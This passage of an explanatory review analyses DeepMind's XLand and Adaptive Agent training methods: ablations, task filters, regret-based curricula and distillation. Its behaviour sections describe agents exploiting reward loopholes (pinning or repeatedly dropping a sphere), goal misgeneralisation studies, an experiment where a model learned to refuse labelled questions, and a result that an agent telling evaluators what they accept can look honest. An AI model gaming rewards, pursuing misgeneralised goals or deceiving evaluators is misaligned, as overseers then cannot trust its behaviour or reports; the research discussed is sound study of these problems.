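- Breadth of tasks. Every agent that trained on many tasks drew on the full range that the generator could produce. The researchers didn't compare, for example, 100 games with 10,000, so the ablations can't show how much of the final agent's ability depended on variety.
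- A hand-shaped reward. No agent received a bonus for moving towards the purple sphere or for completing part of a goal. The results show that beginners needed some kind of help, but not that the filter and self reward-play were better than ordinary reward shaping.
- Predicate labels. No experiment removed the labels on their own. The simpler network in the later ablation may have gone without them, but the paper doesn't specify this. If it did, some of the 30% loss could be due to the missing labels and not to the network's structure.
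- Later generations without a teacher. Every agent in the later ablation had a teacher, as did every agent in generations 2 to 5. Nobody therefore knows whether the filter and the goal reward could have produced a similar agent from scratch, given enough time.

The last of these gaps matters most for self reward-play, which could affect generations 3 to 5 only through the teachers and co-players it had trained. If the filter alone could eventually have got an untrained agent learning, self reward-play only saved time. Otherwise, the final agent depended on an exploration reward that its designers had dropped three generations earlier.

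### Was it the tasks or the training process?

In notes from a 2022 workshop on open-ended learning, Kevin Frans, then a master's student at MIT, described the rich set of games as XLand's main idea and population-based training as "a side point". Frans wrote that agents trained on so many games "have no choice but to become generally capable", and that building a general AI becomes a problem of game design. The workshop was part of the machine learning conference ICLR, whose programme also lists a workshop talk on the XLand paper by Wojciech Czarnecki, one of its authors.

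The ablations partly support Frans on population-based training, since removing it caused the smallest loss in the later experiment. But they contradict the idea that agents had no choice but to become capable. Agents with access to the same rich set of games learned no meaningful policy without the filter or self reward-play.

Frans also wrongly describes XLand's rewards as depending on the distance between an agent and a ball. The goal reward takes no account of distance beyond the 1-metre threshold. If it did, a beginner would learn something from almost every step towards the ball or away from it, and a rich set of tasks might well be enough. The additions were there largely to make up for the lack of this feedback.

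A more generous reading of Frans would count the filter, which chooses the right tasks for each agent, as part of a rich set of tasks. Elsewhere in the notes, Frans praises methods that generate tasks an agent is only just able to solve, and warns that an agent may learn nothing from tasks that are too far beyond it. The results fit this reading much better, because the filter had the largest measured effect in the later ablation. But it also means that variety needs a selection process, which somebody has to design.

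Stooke and colleagues take the opposite view, reporting in their abstract that "pure reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of training tasks does not succeed". A fixed distribution is a mix of tasks that stays the same throughout training. The early ablation supports this claim for agents just starting to learn, but the later ablation supports a weaker version, since students with a teacher kept about a third of the full method's score when they trained on unfiltered tasks.

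The claim is also about only one mix of tasks, whose many competitive games and difficult worlds made it harder for an untrained agent. A fixed mix with far more simple goals, such as finding a single object in an open room, might have given an agent enough early rewards to get started. The agent might then have stalled once it had mastered the easy tasks. The researchers didn't report trying such a mix.

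In its announcement, DeepMind called the lack of varied training tasks a major reason earlier agents couldn't adapt to new games, which is close to what Frans argues. Variety could be necessary for general ability without being sufficient. The ablations are good evidence that it wasn't sufficient in XLand. They can't show that it was necessary, because the paper has no agent that received all the same help but trained on only a few games. DeepMind later tested this with AdA by varying the range of training tasks.

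## Observed behaviour: what the trained agents pursued and assumed

The ablations measured only the agents' scores, so the best evidence of how the agents earned them and what they assumed comes from the 42 hand-written tasks that Stooke and colleagues kept out of training. Some of these tasks break rules that the generator always followed.

The final agent scored at least once in 36 of the 42 tasks. In three of the other six, it had to get a co-player to a particular place. In two more, it had to use objects to climb to a higher floor or cross a wide gap. In the last, it could see a cube but couldn't walk straight to it. Scoring once is a low bar. For example, one of the 36 tasks rewards a player for staying where it starts, so even a player that soon walks away will score.

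For some tasks, the researchers also describe what their agents did, in a few cases from a single episode. One episode can show that an agent is able to do something, or refute a claim that it never does, but it can't show how often the agent does it and usually can't show why. The researchers write "often" and "sometimes" without giving counts. DeepMind acknowledges in its announcement that intentions are hard to pinpoint in XLand because the behaviour often looks accidental even though it recurs.

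### Stop Rolling

In a task called Stop Rolling, a purple sphere starts at the top of a slope with a red floor at the bottom. The player scores whenever the sphere isn't touching the red floor and the player isn't holding it. The generation 4 agent lifted the sphere and let it drop, scoring briefly as it fell. The generation 5 agent threw the sphere up the slope and then tried to block it with its body. It often pinned the sphere against a wall, then scored for the rest of the episode without moving.

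The "not held" requirement closes an obvious loophole, since a player could otherwise pick up the sphere and stand still for two minutes. To see its effect, suppose that lifting the sphere takes 8 timesteps and that it then falls for 3, about as long as a 1-metre drop takes under Earth's gravity. From timestep 100 to the end of the episode, the scores would be roughly as follows:

| What the player does | Score with the requirement | Score without it |
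|---|---|---|
| Holds the sphere in the air | 0 | 800 |
| Keeps lifting and dropping it | 220 | 800 |
| Pins it against a wall | 800 | 800 |

The requirement makes pinning the sphere worth far more than either alternative. The generation 4 agent had found a poor method, which earned less reward than a better one would have. This differs from typical specification gaming, where unintended behaviour earns the most reward.

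Stooke and colleagues describe the task as keeping the sphere off the bottom floor without holding it. Pinning the sphere fits that description if "holding" means gripping with the beam. Lifting and dropping it hardly fits, because the agent keeps handling the sphere. That behaviour earns reward only because the reward at each moment depends on the state at that moment.

The goal leaves another loophole. In one version of the task, the player has the gadget that briefly removes objects, which then return to their starting places. The player could tag the sphere whenever it neared the bottom and score almost continuously, although the sphere would never stop rolling for long.

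Lifting and dropping resembles the behaviour that self reward-play encouraged, since each release satisfies the goal and each grab undoes it. The earliest agents in generation 4's line of teachers were trained on that reward, so generation 4 may have inherited the behaviour. But generation 5 came from the same line and behaved differently, and no experiment tested whether the behaviour was inherited.

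### Chasms, missing ramps and followers

In the gap tasks, the player has to get near an object on the far side of a chasm. It can cross by building a ramp from loose objects, but if it falls in, it can't get out. The agents fell in and stayed there. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agents assumed they couldn't get trapped.

The agents' failure in worlds with traps is the clearest sign in XLand of an assumption that came from the world generator. A documented rule kept traps out of the worlds throughout training, so an agent that fell off a ledge lost only the time it took to walk back.

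The case is still inconclusive. An agent that couldn't build the ramp would score nothing on the near side either, so it lost no points by falling in and might have behaved the same way even if it had recognised the danger. The final agent also scored in a version with a smaller gap, so the gap's width or the agent's building skill mattered too. A better test would offer a long, safe path around the chasm. An agent that still took the short way and fell in would almost certainly be treating the drop as harmless.

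In another task, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor, but the world had no ramp, unlike generated worlds, where every upper floor is guaranteed a way up. The agent circled the block and started throwing objects around. After about 5 seconds, a slab landed with one end on the upper floor. The agent froze it in place with its gadget, walked up it and reached the pyramid. DeepMind's announcement shows agents reaching the pyramid in several different ways, so this probably wasn't just one lucky throw. But the agents failed when they had to build several ramps, and the final agent never scored in the listed task of using objects to climb to a higher floor.

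The agent may have coped better with a missing ramp than with a chasm because it could keep throwing things until something worked, whereas one fall into the chasm ended the attempt. The generator had supplied only worlds where almost every mistake could be undone, and trial and error is a good strategy in such worlds.

In the follower task, the final agent never led the co-player to the target floor until it was fine-tuned. Stooke and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others intend. The agent couldn't see the co-player's goal and would have had to experiment to discover that the co-player was following it.

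A simpler explanation is that the agent had little chance to learn that its own movements could bring a co-player to a floor. Most tasks that required an agent to move a co-player were impossible, and the task filter rejected tasks in which the agent never scored. The agent succeeded quickly after fine-tuning, which suggests that it had lacked only this experience.

According to Stooke and colleagues, the final agent also tagged any player holding an object relevant to its own goal, whatever that player intended. In a game based on rock-paper-scissors, a player scored for holding a sphere unless the co-player held one of a colour that beat it. The co-player wanted only the yellow sphere. The agent could have picked up the purple one, which would have let both players succeed, but it stole the yellow one and kept it. The goal reward gave it no reason to prefer the outcome in which both succeeded.

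A separate experiment suggests the opposite. An agent could score by moving either of two equally distant spheres to an orange floor, while its co-player needed one of them on a grey floor. During generation 5's training, the agent became more likely to choose the sphere that the co-player didn't need, even though this didn't raise its average return in that game. The researchers ran 1,000 episodes for each pairing of 13 saved versions of the agent, so this is much stronger evidence than a single episode, but all the episodes took place in one world. Together, the two results suggest that the agent had no general disposition to fight or cooperate, and that its treatment of others depended on the situation.

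### Signs that the agents followed their stated goals

None of these failures shows that an agent was pursuing a fixed aim of its own. Stooke and colleagues tested for something close to this by changing the goal partway through an episode, which never happened in training. They used 500 tasks with single-predicate goals and co-players that didn't move. The agent played for 450 timesteps with one goal and then 900 with another, and only the second part counted towards its score. It scored almost the same as when the researchers reset its memory at the change.

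An agent that ignored its stated goal, or kept pursuing the old one, would have done much worse. The test covers only simple goals without competition, though. The agent also had a minute to explore the world before the change, which could have offset a small loss in performance from switching goals. Stooke and colleagues attribute the result partly to the network's goal-independent memory, which the agent can combine with a new goal immediately.

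The agent showed similar flexibility in an episode with three options. It was carrying a black pyramid towards an orange floor, as one option required, when it saw a yellow sphere. Its estimate for another option, bringing the pyramid near the sphere, rose sharply, and it did that instead.

The agent could also recognise success without observing the reward. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity at 180,000 moments of play and grouped similar patterns into 900 clusters, without using reward information. They then checked whether each cluster contained mostly rewarded or unrewarded moments. Using a single cluster centre, they could identify rewarded moments with a balanced accuracy of over 75%.

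This is good evidence that the network held the information, but weaker evidence of what an agent can learn from reward, because training on predicate labels had already taught the network much of what it needed to recognise success. The analysis also can't show whether the agent used the information when choosing its actions.

A puzzle with three cubes gives some reason to think that it did. The black and yellow cubes both had to be near the purple one but not near each other, which can be done by putting the purple cube between them. The agent first pushed all three together. At about 10 seconds it looked at the result and began to rearrange the cubes, because black and yellow were too close. It tried several more arrangements and happened on a correct one at about 50 seconds. Then it looked again and stopped.

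The agent stopped shuffling at a correct arrangement, which suggests that it recognised it, though the shuffling alone could be aimless. The evidence is mixed because the agent's estimate of future reward didn't show the confidence the researchers associated with success. The researchers suggest that the agent may fall back on trial and error when it doesn't understand a task well enough to solve it directly. That seems right, since an agent that understood the puzzle would have put the purple cube in the middle much sooner.

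### Wrong goals and wrong assumptions

A correct reward doesn't guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran to the end and generally ignored the coin. The levels were highly varied in other ways, which didn't prevent the failure, but placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made it much less common.

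XLand makes this kind of mistake less likely. The CoinRun agent never received a stated goal, so "reach the coin" and "run to the right" fitted its experience equally well. An XLand agent receives its goal as an input, and a substitute aim would have to earn reward across hundreds of thousands of different games. But varying the goals doesn't prevent an agent from relying on an assumption that holds in every training world, such as that there are no traps.

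Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe a closer parallel in a different DeepMind agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order. In training it often had a guide that always took the correct route. When the researchers substituted a guide that took a wrong route, the agent kept following it and lost points, even though, unlike the XLand agent, it could observe its rewards. The guide's reliability never varied in training, just as traps never appeared in XLand. The researchers note that many of their other examples were designed to fail and so reveal little about how common the problem is, but this one arose in an agent built for another purpose.

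Shah and colleagues also propose a way to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill. They count an agent as capable of a task if it can learn the task quickly compared with learning from scratch. Goal misgeneralisation requires both this capability and behaviour that fits some other goal. In the follower task, the agent meets the first condition, because fine-tuning worked, but nothing suggests that it was competently pursuing another goal. In the chasm tasks, it isn't clear that the agent could have built the ramp. The XLand failures are therefore better evidence of wrong assumptions than of wrong goals.

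More recent experiments show that unintended preferences can be very consistent. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach one or two kinds of object in mazes, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, most of them new to it. In about 90% of the pairs, a simple score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often, although nothing in training had required consistent preferences. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in their maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature matters more to an agent therefore seems to depend on the details of the experiment.

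Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training survived a second stage with a different goal. This makes it more plausible that XLand agents kept habits from earlier generations. But the comparison is loose because they continued training the same network, whereas each XLand generation started with new networks that imitated a teacher for a limited time.

An agent that achieves its stated goal may still be drawn to other things. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language-model agent always succeeded when it had to fetch a key and unlock a door, but objects that only looked like goals also influenced its behaviour when they had no use.

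Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately produced a more extreme failure. They first taught a small language model to mix two behaviours, one of answering questions labelled A and refusing those labelled B, and the other the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. Because the researchers built in the tendency to refuse, the experiment shows that correct rewards can select for such a failure, but not that it is likely to arise naturally.

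Better training scores can't expose a flaw that never affects behaviour in training. Two XLand agents that differ only in whether they would avoid a trap can look the same there. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about honesty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*: no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct, because an agent that gives whatever answers its evaluators would accept can look the same in training as an honest one.

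Training on a few situations where such agents would behave differently may not be enough to correct them. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of levels with such situations in three simple games. With ordinary random sampling, agents in two of the games learned the wrong goal until these levels made up about 10% of training. In the third, about 1% was enough. Rare levels can fail to correct an agent because they have little effect on its average score. If 1% of worlds contain a chasm, an agent that always falls in loses at most 1% of the best possible average score, and training may stop before correcting so small a loss.

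Abdel Sadek and colleagues had more success when they selected levels by regret, the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score. This made the rare levels more common in training and usually, though not always, reduced the failures. XLand's filter, by contrast, would reject a chasm world in which the agent always fell in and scored nothing, because even the filter's loosest setting required the agent to beat the random policy at least once in ten attempts.

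Selecting by regret would favour that world, but only if the program correctly estimated that a good score was possible. One practical method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested estimates the best possible score in a level from the agent's highest score there so far. If the agent had never crossed the chasm, that estimate would be zero, and so would the estimated regret. When the researchers started with no revealing levels, selection by regret could prevent the failure only if the program could also create such levels by editing existing ones.

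## The 2023 Adaptive Agent: a second experiment with different additions

The Adaptive Agent (AdA) was a second test of the goal reward, with different additions. Its designers selected tasks for the main agents by estimated regret. They also changed the tasks themselves, so the additions alone don't explain every difference between AdA and the 2021 agent.

### Hidden rules and repeated trials

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes XLand 2.0, a new version of the world that adds production rules. Each rule has a condition, such as the yellow sphere being near the black cube, and a list of objects to create. When the condition holds, the simulator replaces the objects in the condition with the listed ones. If the list is empty, the original objects disappear.

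The goals became simpler. Each is a single predicate or its negation, with no options to choose between and no mention of floors. The difficulty comes from the rules instead. The generator picks a goal, then adds a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger in the right order to create the objects it needs. It also adds up to ten irrelevant objects and some dead-end rules, which can use up an object the player needs and make the task unsolvable. Finally, it hides some of this information from the player, such as a whole rule, the identity of an object, or the relation in a condition.

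The rules partly fill a gap in the original goal language, which couldn't specify an order of events. If a designer wants the player to hold a purple sphere, but only after visiting the black cube, the world can now start without a purple sphere and have a rule that turns the cube into one when the player comes near. The reward still depends only on the present state, but that state now includes a purple sphere only if the player has visited the cube.

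Because a player often can't know the rules in advance, AdA gets several attempts at each task, called trials. A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 timesteps. The simulator then resets the world, but the agent keeps its memory. The trials on one task make up an episode, which has one to six trials in training and up to 13 in testing. Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that it can use its memory to work out a new task. Researchers call this kind of training meta-reinforcement learning. After training, the network no longer changes, and all further learning takes place in its memory.

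In a hand-written task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One hidden rule creates the cube when the right two objects touch, and another destroys the objects when the wrong two touch. In one published episode, AdA brought the wrong pair together in its first trial and scored 0. It found the right pair in the second trial and scored 13, then took a better route in the third and scored 16.

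The team tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks held out of training. It divided each score by the best score of a copy of AdA that had trained on the test tasks. According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, AdA earned some reward in 88% of the tasks on a single trial. Between one trial and 13, its score at the 20th percentile rose from 0.04 to 0.61, and the share of tasks in which it scored above 0.8 rose from 40% to 72%. On 30 hand-written tasks, AdA's median score improved over repeated trials about as quickly as that of trained human players.

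### A reward the agent can see

The simulator computes the goal reward as before. AdA's policy receives the previous timestep's reward as an input, both during and after training, whereas the 2021 policy never received reward as an input.

AdA needs the reward as an input to learn within an episode, because after trying a pair of objects it needs a signal of whether the attempt worked. This input also replaces some of the help given to the 2021 agent, whose network had to learn from labels whether a predicate was true. When a goal is a single predicate, the reward gives AdA that information.

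Because AdA observes its reward, it would detect a spoiled success at the next timestep. This also removes the main reason Stooke and colleagues gave for self reward-play, which was the risk of spoiling a success without noticing. The drawback is that AdA can adapt this way only if someone keeps computing the reward after training, which is easy in a simulator but could be a large part of the work outside one.

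The discount is again 0.99, and it applies across the whole episode, including the breaks between trials. A point earned one full trial later is therefore worth 0.99⁷⁵, or about 0.47 of a point, for the shortest possible trials, and 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, for the longest. This gives the agent little reason to sacrifice reward now for information that will help in a later trial.

AdA's behaviour fits this incentive. It receives the number of remaining trials as an input, but its first-trial scores were almost identical in one-trial and eight-trial episodes. An agent that used early trials mainly to explore would probably have scored lower in the first trial of an eight-trial episode. The team suggests that AdA's approach may be the best one for these tasks, or that the discount may have discouraged exploration. If the discount is responsible, it implicitly specifies how much effort an agent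 should put into learning about its task.

### Filtering against a player that does nothing

The team describes three key components of its training method: a curriculum, a model-based learning algorithm with a large memory, and distillation. The team developed two curricula. The simpler one, no-op filtering, extends the 2021 task filter but compares the agent with a player that takes no action at all. It works as follows:

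1. The program draws a task from a large pool that the team generated in advance.
2. The agent and the inactive player each attempt it ten times, with one trial per attempt. The agent doesn't learn from these attempts.
3. The program checks that the inactive player never scores more than 110% of the trial's length.
4. It checks that the agent scores at least 40% of the trial's length in no more than five attempts.
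5. It checks that the agent's actions make a difference. At least one attempt must beat the inactive player's best score by 1% of the trial's length, or at least three must fall short of its worst score by the same margin.
6. It checks that the agent's best and worst scores differ by at least 1% of the trial's length.
7. If the task passes every check, the agent practises it for 30 episodes.

With these settings, the check in step 3 rejects nothing, because no player can score for more than 100% of a trial. The remaining checks are looser than they were with the illustrative 2021 values. A task in which the agent succeeds three times in ten would pass, as long as doing nothing earns no reward. The limits are proportions of the trial's length, so they suit tasks of different durations better than fixed numbers of points would.

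Step 5 corrects a possible bias in the 2021 filter, which tended to exclude tasks where the goal was already met at the start. Suppose the inactive player scores 100% in such a task, while the agent keeps interfering and scores 10% in six attempts and 90% in four. The new filter accepts this task, so the agent can practise leaving a good situation alone. But such tasks may have been rare, because the generator normally makes the goal depend on objects the player has to create.

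### Prioritised level replay

The second curriculum keeps an archive of useful tasks and returns to them. It adapts a method from *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), in which a level is a single configuration of the environment. AdA's version works as follows:

1. The program draws new tasks at random from the pool and has the agent play each one without learning from it.
2. It gives each task a fitness score, which estimates how much the agent still has to learn there.
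3. It adds promising tasks to an archive that holds up to 1,000. Once the archive is full, a new task can enter only by replacing the one with the lowest fitness.
4. When the archive contains at least 900 tasks, the program starts to replay them. At each draw, it picks an archived task for training with a probability of 20%, and otherwise evaluates a new one.
5. It updates the scores as the agent improves. A task can stay in the archive for as long as its fitness remains high.

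The probability of replaying a given task is

P = (1 − ρ) × P_S + ρ × P_C

where P_S favours tasks with high fitness, P_C favours those the agent hasn't played for a long time, and ρ is 0.2 for AdA. A task with a 0.5% share by fitness and a 0.1% share by time would have a probability of 0.42%. The second term matters because a fitness score goes out of date as the agent learns.

True regret would require knowing the best possible score, so AdA's fitness measures how wrong the agent's predictions are. At each timestep, the network estimates the future reward, v. The error is

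|r + 0.99 × v′ − v|

where r is the reward that follows and v′ is the next estimate. If the agent expects 20 points, receives 1, and then expects 25, the error is |1 + 24.75 − 20| = 5.75. An accurate set of predictions would give an error close to 0. The program averages the errors over the last trial only, because surprises in earlier trials may just mean that the agent is exploring sensibly. It then adjusts the average for the number of trials, so that tasks with few trials don't dominate the archive.

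Prediction error is an imperfect substitute for regret. Like other estimates of regret, it can miss a task in which the agent always fails, because an agent that expects 0 and scores 0 makes no error. It also overrates tasks that depend on luck, because the agent keeps making errors even after it has nothing left to learn.

AdA's version trains the agent only on archived tasks, an approach from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021). That paper shows that a modified form of the method can guarantee robust behaviour once the agent and the choice of levels reach an equilibrium, where neither can improve by changing alone. The guarantee gives limited reassurance about AdA, because AdA was still improving when training stopped and its fitness score only approximates regret. Even so, according to *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), the method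 works well enough in practice that other researchers have widely adopted and extended it.

### Results against uniform sampling

Agents with either curriculum clearly outperformed agents trained on tasks drawn uniformly from the pool. They had higher median scores on the first trial and after several trials, and they learned more from the same number of training steps. Prioritised replay did better than no-op filtering, especially when the agent had many trials. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that traces the research leading to AdA, describes this advantage as slight. For the same amount of computation, no-op filtering was slightly ahead at first, but prioritised replay later overtook it.

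The team trained only one agent for each condition. To measure how much scores varied by chance, it separately trained five agents that differed only in their random starting weights. The standard deviation of their median scores was at most 0.04 for any number of trials, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best known score. The gains from a curriculum were well above this, so luck is unlikely to explain them.

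With either curriculum, the mix of training tasks shifted from simpler to more complex ones as the agent improved, although neither method measures complexity. The mix had shifted similarly in 2021.

AdA also showed that an agent can start from scratch with the goal reward and a task filter but no exploration reward, which the 2021 ablations had left open. The single-player AdA had a smaller teacher, which trained without a teacher of its own for 25 billion steps, using prioritised replay and no shaping rewards. That smaller agent learned enough to be a useful guide, so self reward-play was unnecessary in XLand 2.0.

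It may still have been necessary in 2021. AdA's first teacher could see its reward, had a different network and learning algorithm, and played short trials with single-predicate goals and no opponents. Any of these differences could have made the first rewards easier to find.

### A larger memory and a predictive model

AdA learns with Muesli, a model-based algorithm, which means the network also learns to predict the consequences of actions. It predicts the reward, the agent's future return and the policy's action probabilities for up to four steps ahead. The algorithm compares these predictions with what happened and with improved estimates of which actions were good. This gives the network more to learn from, but every training target still derives from the goal reward and the agent's own play.

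AdA's memory is a Transformer, a network whose attention mechanism can look up relevant moments from earlier in the episode. It covers about 1,800 timesteps, enough for six trials of maximum length. The team compared it with an ordinary recurrent network, which compresses the past into a running summary. With the same total number of parameters (adjustable values in the network), the recurrent agent failed to adapt over repeated trials, but adding attention to it recovered most of the Transformer's performance.

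The main agents had up to 533 million parameters. Unlike the 2021 network, their network has no component built around "and" and "or". Goals with a single predicate don't need one. The design therefore supplies less knowledge about the structure of goals, but it helps the agent remember what it has tried, which is very useful when trials are repeated.

### What distillation added

Imitation lasted as long as in 2021 and had the same weight, but AdA imitated its teacher even at timesteps that brought a reward. This was less risky than it would have been in 2021, because AdA's teacher had trained on the goal reward, not on self reward-play.

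Distillation made larger networks worthwhile. Without a teacher, a network with 533 million parameters did much worse after 22 billion steps than one with 76 million. When both learned from a 76-million-parameter teacher, the larger network did clearly better. This is good evidence that size alone would not have produced the improvement.

A second comparison used a teacher and student of the same size. After the teacher had trained for 25 billion steps, the researchers compared continuing its training with starting a new student network that imitated it. The student scored considerably higher than the teacher that kept training, particularly at the 20th percentile, even when the researchers counted the teacher's earlier experience as part of the student's training. A third generation added a smaller gain.

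This test separates the effects more cleanly than the 2021 comparison of generations 4 and 5, where the newer agents also had an additional co-player. A new network without a teacher would presumably have repeated the first network's progress, so the student's advantage depends on imitation as well as a fresh start. The team suspects that networks form poor internal representations early in training and have trouble discarding them. If so, the teacher lets a new network skip that early stage.

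### Do more tasks help?

To test whether breadth helps, the AdA team compared two pools of tasks:

| Pool | Worlds | Games | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 4,000 | 50,000 | 200 million |
| Larger | 50,000 | 500,000 | 25 billion |

Agents of the same size scored higher after training on the larger pool of tasks, with the clearest gains on the tasks they were weaker at. The network with 175 million parameters benefited more than the one with 76 million. All the agents trained for 25 billion steps with no-op filtering and had the same teacher, so this is good evidence that the wider range of tasks itself helped.

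The agents couldn't have used up even the smaller pool, so the number of combinations probably didn't matter. An episode lasts at least 75 timesteps and each accepted task gets 30 episodes, so 25 billion steps cover at most about 11 million tasks, or 6% of the smaller pool. But tasks in the smaller pool reuse the same games about ten times as often. An agent can learn habits that suit those particular games and worlds. The team suggests large networks are especially prone to this kind of overfitting.

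Even the smaller pool had 50,000 games, so the result shows that more variety helped an agent that already had a wide range of games, but not how an agent would have done with only 100. Every agent also had a filter and a teacher, so the result can't show whether variety could replace either one. The poor results from uniform sampling suggest that it couldn't.

The team also varied the complexity of the worlds. One set of agents trained in 4,000 different landscapes, and another trained in a single empty room with 5,000 arrangements of the objects. Both sets had 50,000 games. Performance in the room started to fall once the networks exceeded 112 million parameters, but in the varied landscapes it kept rising up to the largest size tested, 175 million.

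This fits the argument that a richer environment gives a more capable agent more to learn, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison of pools. The team tested each set of agents on its own kind of world, so the results don't show which would do better on the same tasks. The teachers also differed. The teacher for the empty room came from a line of more than six generations that began in the original XLand, and the team acknowledges it can't separate the effect of the teacher from the effect of complexity.

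### The two systems compared

| | 2021 agent | AdA |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Self reward-play for two generations, then the goal reward | The goal reward throughout |
| Reward visible to the policy | No | Yes, from the previous timestep |
| Task selection | Comparison with a random player, using thresholds that adapt | Prioritised replay for the main agents, no-op filtering in many experiments |
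| Exploration aid | Self reward-play | No extra reward, but repeated trials with memory |
| Teacher | Best agent of the previous generation, from generation 2 onwards | A smaller agent trained from scratch |
| Population | Several agents, with automatic copying and adjustment | One agent, with settings chosen by the researchers |
| Network | Recurrent memory, goal attention and predicate labels | Transformer memory and a predictive model |

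Both systems use task selection and distillation, so these are the additions that XLand agents most likely needed. Only one of the systems uses self reward-play, population-based training and the goal-attention network, so none of these is essential to learning from the goal reward in every version of XLand.

In 2023 the team dropped the population of agents but kept the preference for breadth. To choose settings for its best agent, the team ranked candidates by their median scores on hand-written tasks. One candidate ranked above another only if it did at least as well for every number of trials and better for at least one. This is close to the 2021 selection rule, except that people applied it between training runs. Because the team used these tasks to choose the settings, AdA's results on them may be slightly too high, although AdA never trained on them.

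The new additions also introduce assumptions. AdA learned from dead-end rules that some actions can't be undone within a trial, which the 2021 agents rarely had to learn. But the environment resets after every trial except the last, so a ruined attempt wastes at most 40 seconds. Training therefore rewards an agent for experimenting with actions that would be reckless if it had only one chance.

A separate version of AdA trained on an equal mixture of single-player tasks and two-player tasks in which both players always had the same goal. In tests, two copies of it learned to divide the work and pass objects over a wall. Its co-players in training could play badly, since the pool began with one that acted at random, but they never had a reason to compete. Training therefore gave it no experience of another player trying to keep the purple sphere for itself.

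The generated tasks also limited what AdA learned to try. In a task called Spacer Tool, two objects must end up close together, but the player destroys either one by touching or lifting it. The player has to push them with a third object instead. AdA failed, and the team points out that using one object to move another is extremely rare in XLand.

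## Later systems: whether simple rewards still needed the same help

Task selection and a teacher helped both XLand agents. DeepMind kept XLand's code private, so other researchers couldn't repeat its experiments, but some built simpler and much faster worlds with similar rewards, where they could compare ways of choosing tasks over many runs. A related problem has since appeared in language models. They can also learn from a simple reward for success, but they learn nothing useful from a task they always fail.

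### XLand's rules on a grid

*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the hidden rules of XLand 2.0 in a two-dimensional grid. The agent sees only the squares around it and has six actions, such as turning and picking up an object. One rule might turn a blue pyramid and a purple square into a red circle when they lie on neighbouring squares, and the goal might be to put that circle next to a green one. As in XLand 2.0, some rules use up objects the agent needs. XLand-MiniGrid includes ready-made sets of up to three million tasks, with up to 18 rules per task.

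The simple world makes training fast. An agent can train at about a million steps per second on one graphics processor, compared with about 50,000 for the 2021 agents.

*XLand-100B* (2024), which describes a dataset for this kind of task, notes that the rewards are sparse. Nikulin and colleagues gave their agent little help in finding them. It had a standard learning algorithm and a recurrent memory, and they describe no teacher, exploration reward or task filter. In the main experiments the agent wasn't given its goal, so it had to work out both the goal and the rules by trial and error.

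The agent learned to solve some tasks but stayed far from the best possible performance. On the most varied set of tasks, it was still well short after a trillion training steps, five times as many as each agent in the final 2021 generation had. Experience alone was not enough for this agent, but the experiment doesn't show what was missing. It could have been task selection, a teacher or a better network.

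Hiding the goal was probably only part of the problem. In a separate experiment, Nikulin and colleagues gave an agent the goal and the rules and trained it on 65,536 tasks. The agent solved simple new tasks, but its score at the 20th percentile stayed near zero.

The grid version also lacks the original XLand's other players, goals with several options and generated landscapes, so it can't show how much help agents needed because of those features.

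### Choosing tasks the agent sometimes solves

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether popular curricula choose useful tasks. Its four settings were XLand-MiniGrid, a set of mazes, and two tasks in which a simulated robot has to reach a target without collisions, either alone or with three other robots. It compared random sampling with prioritised level replay, the type of curriculum AdA used, and with ACCEL, which also makes altered copies of high-scoring levels.

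Both curricula are meant to favour levels with high regret, which they have to estimate from the agent's rewards and predictions. Rutherford and colleagues found that these estimates were poor at picking out levels the agent could still learn from. They measured this with a quantity they call learnability:

learnability = p × (1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate on a level. The first factor reflects how often the agent gets a success to learn from, and the second how much room it has to improve. Learnability is 0 if the agent always fails or always succeeds, 0.09 if it succeeds one time in ten, and 0.25, the maximum, if it succeeds half the time.

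| Levels | Average success rate | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 69% | 0.01 |
| Archive of prioritised replay | 84% to 85% | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Archive of ACCEL | 94% to 97% | 0.01 |
| Levels chosen by learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

The replay and ACCEL archives were full of levels the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that an agent with a limited view predicts its rewards badly, which makes regret estimates noisy.

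Their alternative, Sampling for Learnability, works as follows:

1. The program generates several thousand random levels.
2. The agent plays them without learning, and the program records its success rate on each.
3. The program keeps the levels with the highest learnability.
4. The agent trains on these for a fixed number of updates, in some settings mixed with new random levels, and the program then starts again.

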